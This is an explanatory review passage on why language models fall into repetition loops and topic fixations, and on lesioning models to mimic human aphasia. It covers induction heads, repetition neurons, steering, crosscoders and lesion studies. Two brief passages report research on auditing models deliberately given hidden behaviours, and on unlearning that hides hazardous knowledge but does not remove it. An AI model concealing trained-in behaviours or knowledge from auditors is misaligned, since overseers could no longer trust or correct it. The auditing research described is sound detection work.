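Top-p sampling gives a rougher comparison because it changes how the software picks a token without changing the model. One natural prompt was a download listing for a Justice League film. With greedy decoding, the model repeated a listing for a Mortal Kombat film. At a threshold of 0.2 it repeated the Justice League listing, and at 0.6 it wrote prose about superhero films. With the copied version of the prompt, the model repeated the Mortal Kombat listing at every threshold, including 1, where the software samples from all the tokens.

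Across the whole set, thresholds below 0.5 hardly reduced looping when the prompt contained few copies of the phrase, though they often changed which phrase the model repeated. With more copies, the model kept to the original phrase after copied prompts, even at high thresholds, but varied the phrase more after natural prompts. According to the paper's discussion section, sampling changes the phrase in the copied condition, but the paper's measurements support this only for prompts with few copies.

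These results aren't fully independent of the confidence measurements, because sampling rarely changes a choice when the model is nearly certain. A small rise in confidence can also make a loop last much longer. In a loop of 20 tokens, if each has a probability of 0.99, the model has an 82% chance of completing one more cycle (0.99²⁰). At 0.999, the chance is 98%.

### Copying from the context

Induction heads are the most likely components for the copying process. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. In "a b c d e c d e", an induction head at the second "e" finds the first "e", which was followed by "c", and raises the score of "c". The rule works for any tokens, so it helps a model pick up a pattern from a few examples. It can also make a model repeat "classic little goblin" after the phrase has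 appeared once, but it can't produce the first mention of a goblin in a conversation.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the model's scores and leave the other heads little influence. This resembles the first explanation of LS's errors, that the old word is too strong. But induction heads probably work as part of wider circuits of features spread over several layers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings.

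Neurons may amplify the copying. *Repetition Neurons* looked for them in four small models by comparing each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before a loop with its average over the 30 tokens after the loop began:

Δ = average during the loop − average before it

Only a few neurons had a large Δ. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons produce it.

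A neuron could have a large Δ just because it responds to repeated text, so the researchers tested whether these neurons cause repetition. For each model, they took 100 new looping texts and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the repetition began. The number of texts with loops fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect. The researchers conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the looping, although ablation can understate a component's role if another component compensates for it.

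They also raised the neurons' activity in texts that didn't loop. In one example, the model finished its sentence about kitchen sinks, then went back and copied what it had written before the intervention. This fits a role in copying better than it fits a general loss of control. But raising the activity of random neurons also caused many loops, so a disturbance unrelated to copying can also lead to repetition.

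It is less clear how repetition neurons and induction heads work together. In one of three models, the neurons were concentrated in some of the same layers as the heads, but in the other two they mostly weren't. *Resource Consumption Threats* cites later experiments in which the neurons often acted downstream of the heads and strengthened their signal.

### Why a loop gains strength

In patients, an old word's influence usually declines with lag, whereas in a language model's loop it grows with each repetition. Mahaut and Franzon credit Xu and colleagues (2022) with discovering this self-reinforcement, and their own probability curves show it.

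A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model is choosing between continuing a phrase and breaking off, and that each copy in the context raises the score for continuing by k. After m copies, the probability of continuing is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + km))

where z is the difference between the two scores before any copies. With invented values of z = −1 and k = 1.5, P is 27% with no copies, 62% with one, 88% with two and 97% with three. Greedy decoding would follow the phrase after a single copy.

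Training on a few repetitive texts might be enough to create this effect. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models on routes through a diagram. At one junction, the training routes returned to the start 30% of the time. When the researchers made one in a thousand training routes loop endlessly between the start and this junction, the model's probability of returning rose towards 100% the longer it looped. Without those rare examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

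An ideal predictor would do the same with such data. In an ordinary route, each return to the start and step back to the root has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so six in a row have a probability of about 0.00009. Endless loops make up 0.001 of the data, but they always repeat this way. After six repetitions, the route is therefore more than ten times as likely to be an endless loop as an ordinary route. The loop then grows stronger even though the model is predicting correctly. Real training data also contain some text that repeats many times.

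### Repetition when the next step is hard

Ivgi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model falls back on repetition when it is uncertain what to write next, for example when it lacks a relevant fact. As Mahaut and Franzon describe it, small models tend to repeat themselves, while larger ones with more training more often produce made-up information.

This is close to the weak-input account of perseveration, in which a person repeats an old word because the new one has too little activation. In a model, the old phrase may have an ordinary copying score and still be repeated because no new continuation scores well. Supplying the missing fact should then stop the loop. But like the first-sound cue that helped LS, it wouldn't show whether the old phrase was too strong or the new one too weak.

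With a model, an investigator can put the same phrase into the context before easy and hard questions, then measure the scores for copying the phrase and for starting the right answer. If only the score for the right answer falls on the hard questions, the weak-input account is correct for that model. If the copying score is already unusually high on easy questions, the phrase is too strong.

Work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, supports a version of the weak-input account. Pipis and colleagues gave several of these models problems from an American mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same stretch of text, 30 units long, appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained to imitate. OpenThinker3-1.5B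 also looped more on harder problems, with a rate of 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest.

In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word from a pair of letters. The researchers took the text just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it, also with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made good progress and didn't loop. Only the model had changed, so the context alone wasn't enough to cause the loop.

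Pipis and colleagues explain the difference with a short proof. Suppose that the right next step varies from problem to problem among n possibilities, and the training data take it with probability 1 − p. The rest of the time, with probability p, they take an easy step, such as restating a known fact. A model that can't tell the n possibilities apart does best in training by dividing the probability among them:

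each hard step: (1 − p)/n  
the easy step: p

If the easy step, going back, has probability p = 0.3 and there are five equally likely hard steps, each hard step gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, even though the model gives a 70% probability to making progress of some kind. This happens because that 70% is divided among five steps, not because the easy step has become more likely.

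They tested this in a diagram with five paths leading from the root, where the small model had trouble learning which path led to the goal. With greedy decoding it shuttled between the start and the root and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, well below the 20% it would have achieved by guessing. When the paths were shorter and easier to learn, it hardly looped at all. More random sampling reduced the looping on the harder task, but even then the model's routes were about 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. (These are figures from a corrected version of the experiments, after a reader found an error in how the researchers had trained the models. The main conclusions didn't change.)

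Uncertainty doesn't explain every loop. In another experiment, all five paths were equally good choices and the model only had to try them until one worked, but it kept returning to the same one or two. From one visit to the next, its top choice stayed the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time, compared with about 20% if the rankings had been unrelated. Having just written the top choice could explain why it stayed the same, but not why the second choice did, because greedy decoding never writes the second choice.

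The second choice persisted, which suggests a standing preference within each problem, more like a patient's favourite word than residual activation. Changing the training data slightly to favour untried paths removed these loops under greedy decoding.

### Circling before repeating

A reasoning model can return to the same idea in different words before it starts to repeat itself exactly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Circular Reasoning*, using 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as calculating long square roots and analysing logical paradoxes. They distinguished numerical loops, in which digits recur, from statement loops, in which sentences recur.

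| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary chat) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops were common in all kinds of open models, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. This is good evidence that a single loop rate can combine separate failures. The strongest models in the table, which newer ones have since replaced, rarely produced statement loops even on these problems.

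Duan and colleagues think the two kinds of loop start differently. A long calculation may correctly produce a run of zeros, which fills the recent context and makes more zeros likely. Statement loops tend to follow a dead end in the reasoning, where the model writes many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, these words were unusually frequent just before a loop and received unusually high attention.

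Once in a loop, the model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetition, little else can influence the next one. This plausibly explains why loops persist, but the researchers only observed the attention and did not alter it. To test the explanation, they could block attention to the last few cycles and see whether the model escapes the loop. To test whether "Wait" triggers loops, they could replace it with a neutral word at the same point.

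To detect circling, they recorded the model's internal activity for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. Before the model began repeating itself exactly, it was already cycling through the same few groups with differently worded sentences. Allison's veteran, who went from halfpennies to "a quarter" and "an eighth", also stayed on an old subject while changing the words. This kind of measure is better suited to topic fixation than a search for repeated text.

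Duan and colleagues used a similar signal as a warning. A classifier gives sentence i a score x_i, which is higher when the model's activity looks like that in a loop. A running total then adds up any excess over the normal level r:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

One odd sentence has little effect on the total, but a long run of them pushes it over a threshold. In eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences in advance. It gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. The test used balanced sets of looping and normal responses. In ordinary use, where loops are less common, most alarms would be false. For example, if 5% of responses loop and the method catches 75% of them with a 30% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in nine will be correct.

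### Turning repetition up and down

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence. It is a set of sparse autoencoders for examining Alibaba's Qwen models. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, each layer has about 64,000 features, of which 50 or 100 describe any one token.

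The Qwen team collected answers in which a model repeated itself endlessly. For each repeated token, they subtracted each feature's activity at the token's first occurrence from its activity at the last. If a model wrote "the answer is 12" forty times, they would compare the first "12" with the fortieth. Because the token is the same, a feature that only represents the number 12 should cancel out.

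The last occurrence also comes much later in the text, so a feature that tracks length could show an increase too. The feature that the team illustrates probably does not track length, because its activity rose sharply when repetition began and stayed high, but remained close to zero throughout an answer without repetition.

The team then steered the model by adding the feature's direction, d, to the residual stream, h:

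new h = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening the repetition features made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition in answers that were prone to it. The second result matters more for diagnosis because it concerns loops the model produced on its own.

The same features were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request and when it copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. They seem to represent repetition in general, so their activity doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, and suppressing them permanently might damage useful copying.

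The team therefore used the features to steer one answer in each group towards repetition during reinforcement learning, so that training could penalise a failure that seldom occurs by itself. Endless repetition fell to a very low level in all three models tested, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. This doesn't confirm the cause, because penalising repetitive text could help whatever produced it.

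*Qwen-Scope* also examined an error that is closer to an intrusion, in which a model answering in another language suddenly switches to Chinese. A Chinese-language feature became more active over several tokens before the first Chinese token appeared. Subtracting that feature just before the switch made switching less frequent, while subtracting a feature for an irrelevant language made almost no difference. An investigator could test a recurring topic in the same way, by checking whether a feature for the topic becomes more active before the first unwanted mention. They could then suppress that feature just before the mention, and suppress an unrelated feature as a control.

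### A fixation made on purpose

In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with a fixation on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had found a feature for the bridge and, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, set it to an artificially high level. The model then brought the bridge into conversations about other things.

As in any steering experiment, the feature was enough to produce the behaviour, but natural fixations may have other causes. A system prompt that demanded constant references to the bridge, or fine-tuning on thousands of stories about it, could produce similar conversations. Raising the score of the word "bridge" just before the software picks a token would also increase the mentions, without changing the earlier layers. Similarly, knowing that scopolamine makes healthy people perseverate doesn't tell clinicians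 why a particular patient does.

If researchers have to push a feature far beyond its normal range before the topic appears, a fixation that occurs while the feature is within that range probably has some other cause. They should first measure the feature in conversations where the topic came up unprompted. If it is unusually active before the first mention, and reducing it to its usual level removes the topic but leaves the rest of the answer intact, they have good evidence that it contributes. They would still need to find out why it was so active, since the prompt, the conversation and the weights could all be responsible.

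### Comparing a model before and after training

If a habit appears after fine-tuning, researchers can compare the model with its earlier version. Suppose that a model starts to mention lighthouses after a company trains it on a new set of stories. The simplest method is to give both versions the same ordinary text, such as a recipe, and subtract one version's internal activity from the other's:

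difference = average of (h_after − h_before)

Because the text has nothing to do with lighthouses, a consistent difference in that direction would suggest that the training caused it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such traces are easy to read after training on a narrow subject. A reward that affects many kinds of answers may leave a fainter trace, mixed with hundreds of other changes.

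Simple subtraction assumes that a given direction means the same thing in both versions, which training may have changed. A crosscoder avoids this assumption. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses one to describe a base model and its trained version with a single shared set of features. In outline, each feature k has one level of activity, f_k, but a separate direction for each model:

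h_before ≈ Σ_k f_k d_k(before)  
h_after ≈ Σ_k f_k d_k(after)

If a feature's direction is long in the trained model and almost zero in the base model, the feature comes mostly from the training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning.

A trained-in topic needn't involve a new feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that were deliberately given hidden behaviours. It reports that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. A model that had just acquired a habit of mentioning lighthouses might therefore have the same lighthouse neurons as before, but activate them in more situations. An investigator who looked only for new features would miss this.

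The same study tested methods of training models to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Training a model out of a topic fixation might also only hide it. Comparing activations in the original, fixated and corrected versions of the model would help show whether this has happened. If the topic still activates strongly in the corrected model but no longer appears in its output, the fixation could return with a different prompt or further training.

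### How readable are single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and crosscoders partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret, since one neuron could respond to several unrelated things. Two groups challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in current models are understandable. He estimates that about 90% have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

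Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which makes the pairing look less arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

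Looking at which words a neuron promotes could make it easier to find the neurons behind a recurring topic. A neuron that is active during discussions of software, cooking and tax might appear to have no clear function, but if it always raises the score of "goblin", its function can be identified from its output. An investigator could list the neurons that do this, find out which are active before an unprompted mention, and switch them off.

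Researchers may have to switch off many neurons, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a small share of neurons matter for any one token. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer chosen for a token increased prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a topic in a large model could depend on many of them.

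## Damaging language models to produce aphasia-like errors

Ablation, or switching off parts of a model, can help find the source of its fixation on goblins only if the resulting errors reveal what those parts normally do. Neurologists have used language errors to infer what parts of the brain do since the 1860s, when Paul Broca linked halting speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Since 2025, several research groups have damaged language models to see whether similar errors appear.

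Most of this work concerns Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and short of grammatical words, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) treats this contrast as strong evidence that grammar and meaning depend on different parts of the brain. The study damaged a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many expert sub-networks. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) covers both mixture-of-experts and ordinary models, and damaged small groups of neurons in the ordinary ones. Both studies reported errors resembling those of the two aphasias.

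### Searching for heads whose loss imitates aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a systematic search for ways to damage language models so that they make aphasia-like errors. The researchers used transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia. The speakers had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and the researchers gave the models the same two tasks.

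To judge the answers, the researchers trained a classifier with five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder aphasias, and "model scrambles", meaning output that only a machine would produce. It classified 83% of new texts correctly. But it had few examples of Wernicke's aphasia to learn from, and recognised only 38% of new Wernicke's transcripts.

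The search for a lesion had three steps:

1. Switch off each attention head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then finds the target, such as Broca's aphasia.
2. Switch off the top-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until that probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put back any heads that the lesion can do without.

The researchers tried this on seven models, with two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), and the search reached its target in 38 of the 42 settings. In one case, they switched off 101 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat. When asked for the story of Cinderella, the model wrote "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still answered that it knew the story.

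The classifier both guided the search and determined whether it had succeeded, so some successes could reflect the classifier's mistakes. Human experts agreed with its labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers, which is reassuring. Even so, a single short answer is weak evidence of a language disorder. When asked how to make a sandwich, one model gave the supposedly Broca-like answer "You have to ask for it!"

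A stricter test is whether the same damage produces the same type of error on other prompts. The researchers gave the models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions several new prompts, and the classifier found the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. Across all the successful lesions, including those in four further models, the damaged models typically answered 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The search had found lesions that impaired language in general, but their effects mostly resembled a particular aphasia only in the answer the search had optimised.

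### How the study removed repetition

This study is a poor guide to perseveration, partly because of its "model scrambles". The researchers collected 259 of these examples from earlier experiments, using a language model to flag stray brackets, repeated tokens, repeated sentences and stock phrases such as "As an AI". Because 233 of them contained a repeated sequence, the classifier learned to treat much repetition as a machine failure, and the search avoided lesions that caused it. A lesion that made a model return to one sentence throughout the Cinderella story would probably have counted as unsuccessful.

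The researchers included such a class because, without it, a search for aphasia tends to find lesions that make a model print the same syllable until it reaches its output limit. They also told the flagging model not to flag repetition that sounded like human hesitation. Because they decided in advance which repetitions sound human, the study can't show whether damaged models and patients repeat themselves in similar ways.

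The second choice was a repetition penalty of 1.25. Before choosing each token, the software changed the score z of every token that had already appeared in the prompt or the answer:

new z = z / 1.25 if z is positive  
new z = 1.25 z if z is negative

If "slipper" has a score of 5, for example, the penalty lowers it to 4 once the word has appeared. Its odds relative to any unused word then fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The penalty is the same whether the word appeared two tokens ago or a hundred. It also discourages legitimate repetition, and the researchers left it out of the tests that asked models to repeat a word, where it would have penalized the correct answer.

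The penalty was introduced because several base models, which have had only the first stage of training, looped on the Cinderella task even when undamaged. Looping was therefore part of these models' normal behaviour under greedy decoding. A fair study of perseveration would allow the looping and measure how much it increased after damage, as clinicians compare patients with healthy people.

### Steering towards an aphasia type

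The same researchers also steered undamaged models. They averaged a model's internal activity while it read transcripts from people with one type of aphasia, subtracted its average activity for transcripts from healthy speakers, and added the resulting direction to its activity while it wrote. For each model and task, they tried eight layers and eight strengths and kept the weakest setting that produced text the classifier labeled aphasic.

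Unlike the lesions, these directions often worked on new prompts. Two experts labelled the answers, and the table shows the number of answers that at least one expert assigned to each type.

| | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards Broca's aphasia (76 answers) | 44 | 9 |
| Steered towards Wernicke's aphasia (77 answers) | 13 | 44 |

This is much better evidence than a classifier's output on the prompt used for the search, but it is still evidence about style. The direction captures anything that distinguishes the two sets of transcripts, which could include their length and how transcribers write down hesitations. Like an actor, a model can imitate halting speech while its command of grammar is intact.

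The Broca and Wernicke directions were also very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. After the researchers removed the direction common to all aphasic speech, the remainders pointed partly in opposite ways. Some opposition was likely from the arithmetic alone, because the remainders for all the aphasia groups, weighted by group size, must add up to zero.

### Matching individual patients' naming errors

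Errors in picture naming are easier to classify than errors in storytelling, which gives a patient more ways to go wrong. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged version of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images as well as text, with 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. All 278 had taken the Philadelphia Naming Test, which has 175 pictures.

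A second classifier, which agreed with expert labels 89% of the time, sorted each answer into one of seven types. For a picture of a butterfly, they are:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
| Semantic (related in meaning) | moth |
| Formal (a real word that sounds similar) | buttercup |
| Mixed (related in both ways) | dragonfly |
| Unrelated | table |
| Neologism (an invented word) | flitterfly |
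| No response | no answer, or a description instead of a name |

Yang and colleagues damaged one of the model's 40 language layers at a time by adding noise to its weights. Each affected weight w became

new w = w (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage. Even at the lowest level, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and at the highest about 31% do. Varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise gave 4,000 conditions, and the researchers ran each with 50 different sets of random numbers.

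The type of error depended on which layers were damaged. Noise in the first ten layers mostly left the model unable to name the picture. Semantic errors were most common after damage to the middle and upper layers (17 to 29), and neologisms were most common after heavy noise in the last dozen layers. Average accuracy rose from 20% with damage to the first layer to 72% with damage to the last.

For each patient, the researchers then looked for a run whose error counts matched the patient's, allowing for the normal variation when the same person takes the test twice. They found a match on at least six of the seven error types for 97.8% of patients, and on all seven for 79.5%.

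Much of this near-perfect matching comes from the size of the search, because each patient had 200,000 runs to match. Yang and colleagues also tested much smaller searches. With only five conditions chosen at random, 35% of patients matched on six error types. When the researchers broke the links between error types, so that a simulated profile might combine the neologisms from one run with the semantic errors from another, 26% still matched. The damaged model's combinations of errors therefore resemble patients' combinations somewhat more than chance would predict.

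Formal errors averaged 38% of responses in the patients who made them most often, but only about 8% in the model, even after damage to its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound, so it seldom turns a failed attempt into a similar-sounding word. In Martin and Dell's naming theory, by contrast, sounds and words activate each other. The same symptom, such as failing to name a butterfly, can therefore arise from different underlying structures.

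### The objection from symptom profiles

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five models with about a billion weights each by setting a random share of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. They scored the results of all 2,528 combinations of model, layer, part and severity, rather than searching for lesions that imitated patients. They compared 112,426 answers with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a sixth of which came from people without aphasia.

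| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic remarks | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Perseveration | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched the template for a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues concluded that human aphasia reflects the particular organisation of the brain and is not the inevitable result of disrupting any system that uses language.

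Roll and colleagues' findings on depth only partly agree with those of Yang and colleagues. Both groups found that damage to early layers did the most harm. But in the models Roll and colleagues tested, neologisms came mainly from damage to the first half of the layers, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect. When they moved to a model with seven billion weights, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The model Yang and colleagues damaged, LLaVA, has 13 billion weights in its language layers, but their damage was stronger and affected every part of a layer at once.

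The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked different questions. The search for aphasia-like lesions and the picture-naming study show that some damage can produce output resembling a patient's, while Roll and colleagues show that damage usually does not.

### Whether anyone measured perseveration

| Study | Task | Comparison with patients | Treatment of repetition |
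|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Tell a story or explain a recipe | Type of aphasia, judged by a classifier and experts | Much of it classed as a machine artefact; penalty applied; no separate rate of perseveration reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Name pictures | Number of responses of each of seven types | Not scored |
| Roll and colleagues | Answer 20 short prompts | Rates and combinations of 19 symptoms | Scored; no penalty |

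The researchers who searched for aphasia-like lesions also had a language model mark some answers for perseveration and 18 other symptoms, but they reported only the total number of symptoms per answer. Only Roll and colleagues reported a rate for perseveration. Their figure of 43.4% may partly reflect their use of greedy decoding, which encourages loops. In a typical example, one damaged model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

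When the task was to write a few sentences, damaged and intact models showed three symptoms (perseveration, stock phrases and off-topic remarks) at nearly the same average rate, 33.4% and 32.3% respectively. In a separate test on one model with damage to a particular part of its layers, random sampling and a repetition penalty of 1.2 reduced the rate of perseveration to zero. The difference between 43.4% and 10.9% therefore reflects how these small models generate text more than what damage does to them.

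The scoring comes from a test that Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted for language models in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*. The test defines perseveration as repeating a word or phrase inappropriately, as in "The ball, the ball, the ball". A scorer could easily confuse this with a separate symptom, well-worn phrases that come easily, as in "Dammit, dammit, dammit". Each text is also scored on its own, so if LS had named a frog "elephant" and then a tomato "elephant", a scorer who saw only the second answer could not have known that it was a repetition.

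Trained speech therapists agreed only modestly when they looked for the battery's symptoms in written texts. Their average kappa was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic scorer, a version of Google's Gemini, had a kappa of 0.26 with the therapists' majority verdict. It was therefore about as reliable as the therapists, but neither measured the symptoms precisely.

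The picture-naming study has the opposite problem. Its seven types depend only on how a response relates to the picture, so LS's "elephant" for a tomato would count as unrelated, and its link to the previous trial would not be recorded. The existing answers could still reveal one kind of perseveration. In one run, the damaged model called a tractor "Ideas". If it also gave that answer to twenty other pictures, it would have a default response like TK's "heest".

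Researchers looking for answers carried over from a recent picture would need to show the pictures one after another in the same conversation, because otherwise the model has no earlier answer to repeat. They should also run the undamaged model and, as Cohen and Dehaene did with patients, shuffle the order of the trials.

### What a dissociation can establish

Suppose patient A names 30% of pictures correctly but repeats 90% of words correctly. This is a single dissociation, like LS's, and it may arise only because naming is the harder task. A tired person may fail to lift a heavy box but still manage a light one, though both tasks use the same muscles.

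Now suppose that patient B shows the reverse pattern:

| | Naming pictures | Repeating words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 90% |
| Patient B | 85% | 40% |

Patient A names fewer pictures than patient B but repeats more words. This is a double dissociation, and difficulty alone can't explain it. Suppose the patients differed only in how much they had left of some general resource, such as attention, and that more of it always improved both tasks. A's worse naming would mean that A had less of the resource than B, but A's better repetition would mean that A had more. Both can't be true, so the patients must differ in at least two ways.

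It doesn't follow that the brain has one module for naming and another for repetition. Roll and colleagues cite a counterexample from 1993, in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged a small network that linked written words to meanings. One set of connections produced an initial estimate of the meaning and another refined it. Damage to the first set impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the second impaired concrete words more. Neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words, because both kinds of word relied on the same parts to different degrees.

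Similarly, the Broca and Wernicke steering directions described above produced opposite patterns of errors, although the two directions were nearly the same. The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped, typically sharing 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion for the same model and task. Across all the pairs, they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. These results do not suggest that the models have a grammar module in one place and a meaning module in another.

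Selection bias is another long-standing concern, because someone who tests enough patients on enough tasks will find opposite extremes by chance. The problem is greater with models, since a researcher can try thousands of lesions in an afternoon. Researchers can address this by retesting the chosen lesion on new material. The 1 success in 184 answers shows how badly an apparently specific lesion can perform.

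Even a real difference between lesions may not help with diagnosis. Roll and colleagues found that damage to attention and damage to the feed-forward parts of a layer, which contain the neurons, had reliably different effects on average. For instance, feed-forward damage made the meaning unclear more often, by 2.7 percentage points. But a classifier that had to infer the damaged part from the symptoms of one lesion in an unfamiliar model was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator who finds one model fixated on goblins also has a single case and faces the same difficulty.

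### When other components take over

Lesion studies also assume that a damaged system is the old system with something missing. In people this is doubtful, because patients recover, relearn words and adopt new strategies. Strokes also follow blood vessels and often damage several functions at once. Researchers avoid much of this with a model, since they choose the site of the damage and the remaining weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. (Yang and colleagues note that retraining the surviving parts of a damaged mixture-of-experts model can partly restore its language.)

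A model can compensate for a removed head even though its weights are fixed, because the removal changes the input, and therefore the output, of heads in later layers. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example in a small model, GPT-2, when they studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several heads copy "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers removed them, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name.

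In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They also found that some late layers normally suppress the leading answer. When an earlier layer supports that answer less strongly, these late layers suppress it less, which makes the damage look smaller than it was.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a search for the source of the goblins. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of "goblin". When an investigator removes it, head B, which normally adds nothing, adds 2. The score falls by only 1 point, so A seems a third as important as it is. If the investigator removes B alone, the score doesn't change, so B seems irrelevant. The score falls by the full 3 points only if the investigator removes both. Measuring each head's direct contribution before and after removing A would show that B compensates for the loss.

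The aphasia search also found many heads that seemed to do nothing. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing any one of 1,305 heads did not change a word of the Cinderella story. Compensation is one possible explanation. Another is that greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a small shift in probabilities can leave the text unchanged. Comparing the probabilities as well as the words would detect such shifts.

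Restoring a part can be just as misleading. The researchers took models with aphasia-like lesions and restored one head's normal activity while the model read the prompt. For a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83% of its heads removed the targeted aphasia. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles, and only 13% resembled healthy speech. The targeted aphasia had usually disappeared because the answer had broken down in a different way, so its disappearance doesn't show that the restored head was essential to normal speech.

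### Where to find a cause and where to intervene

Even if researchers correctly locate the cause of a model's behaviour, that may not be the best place to change it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested this with facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. An existing method located a fact by scrambling the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower", then restoring the original activity at one place at a time until the right answer returned. Hase and colleagues edited the weights at different layers and found that an edit's success had almost no relation to where this method located the fact.

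The method finds places that carry the information needed for the answer, but an edit at a later layer can also succeed by replacing the answer regardless of the information that layer receives. If a model's middle layers produce the idea of a small mischievous creature and its last layers turn that idea into "goblin", an edit to the last layers may remove the word. But it would leave the idea in place, and the model might write "gremlin" instead.

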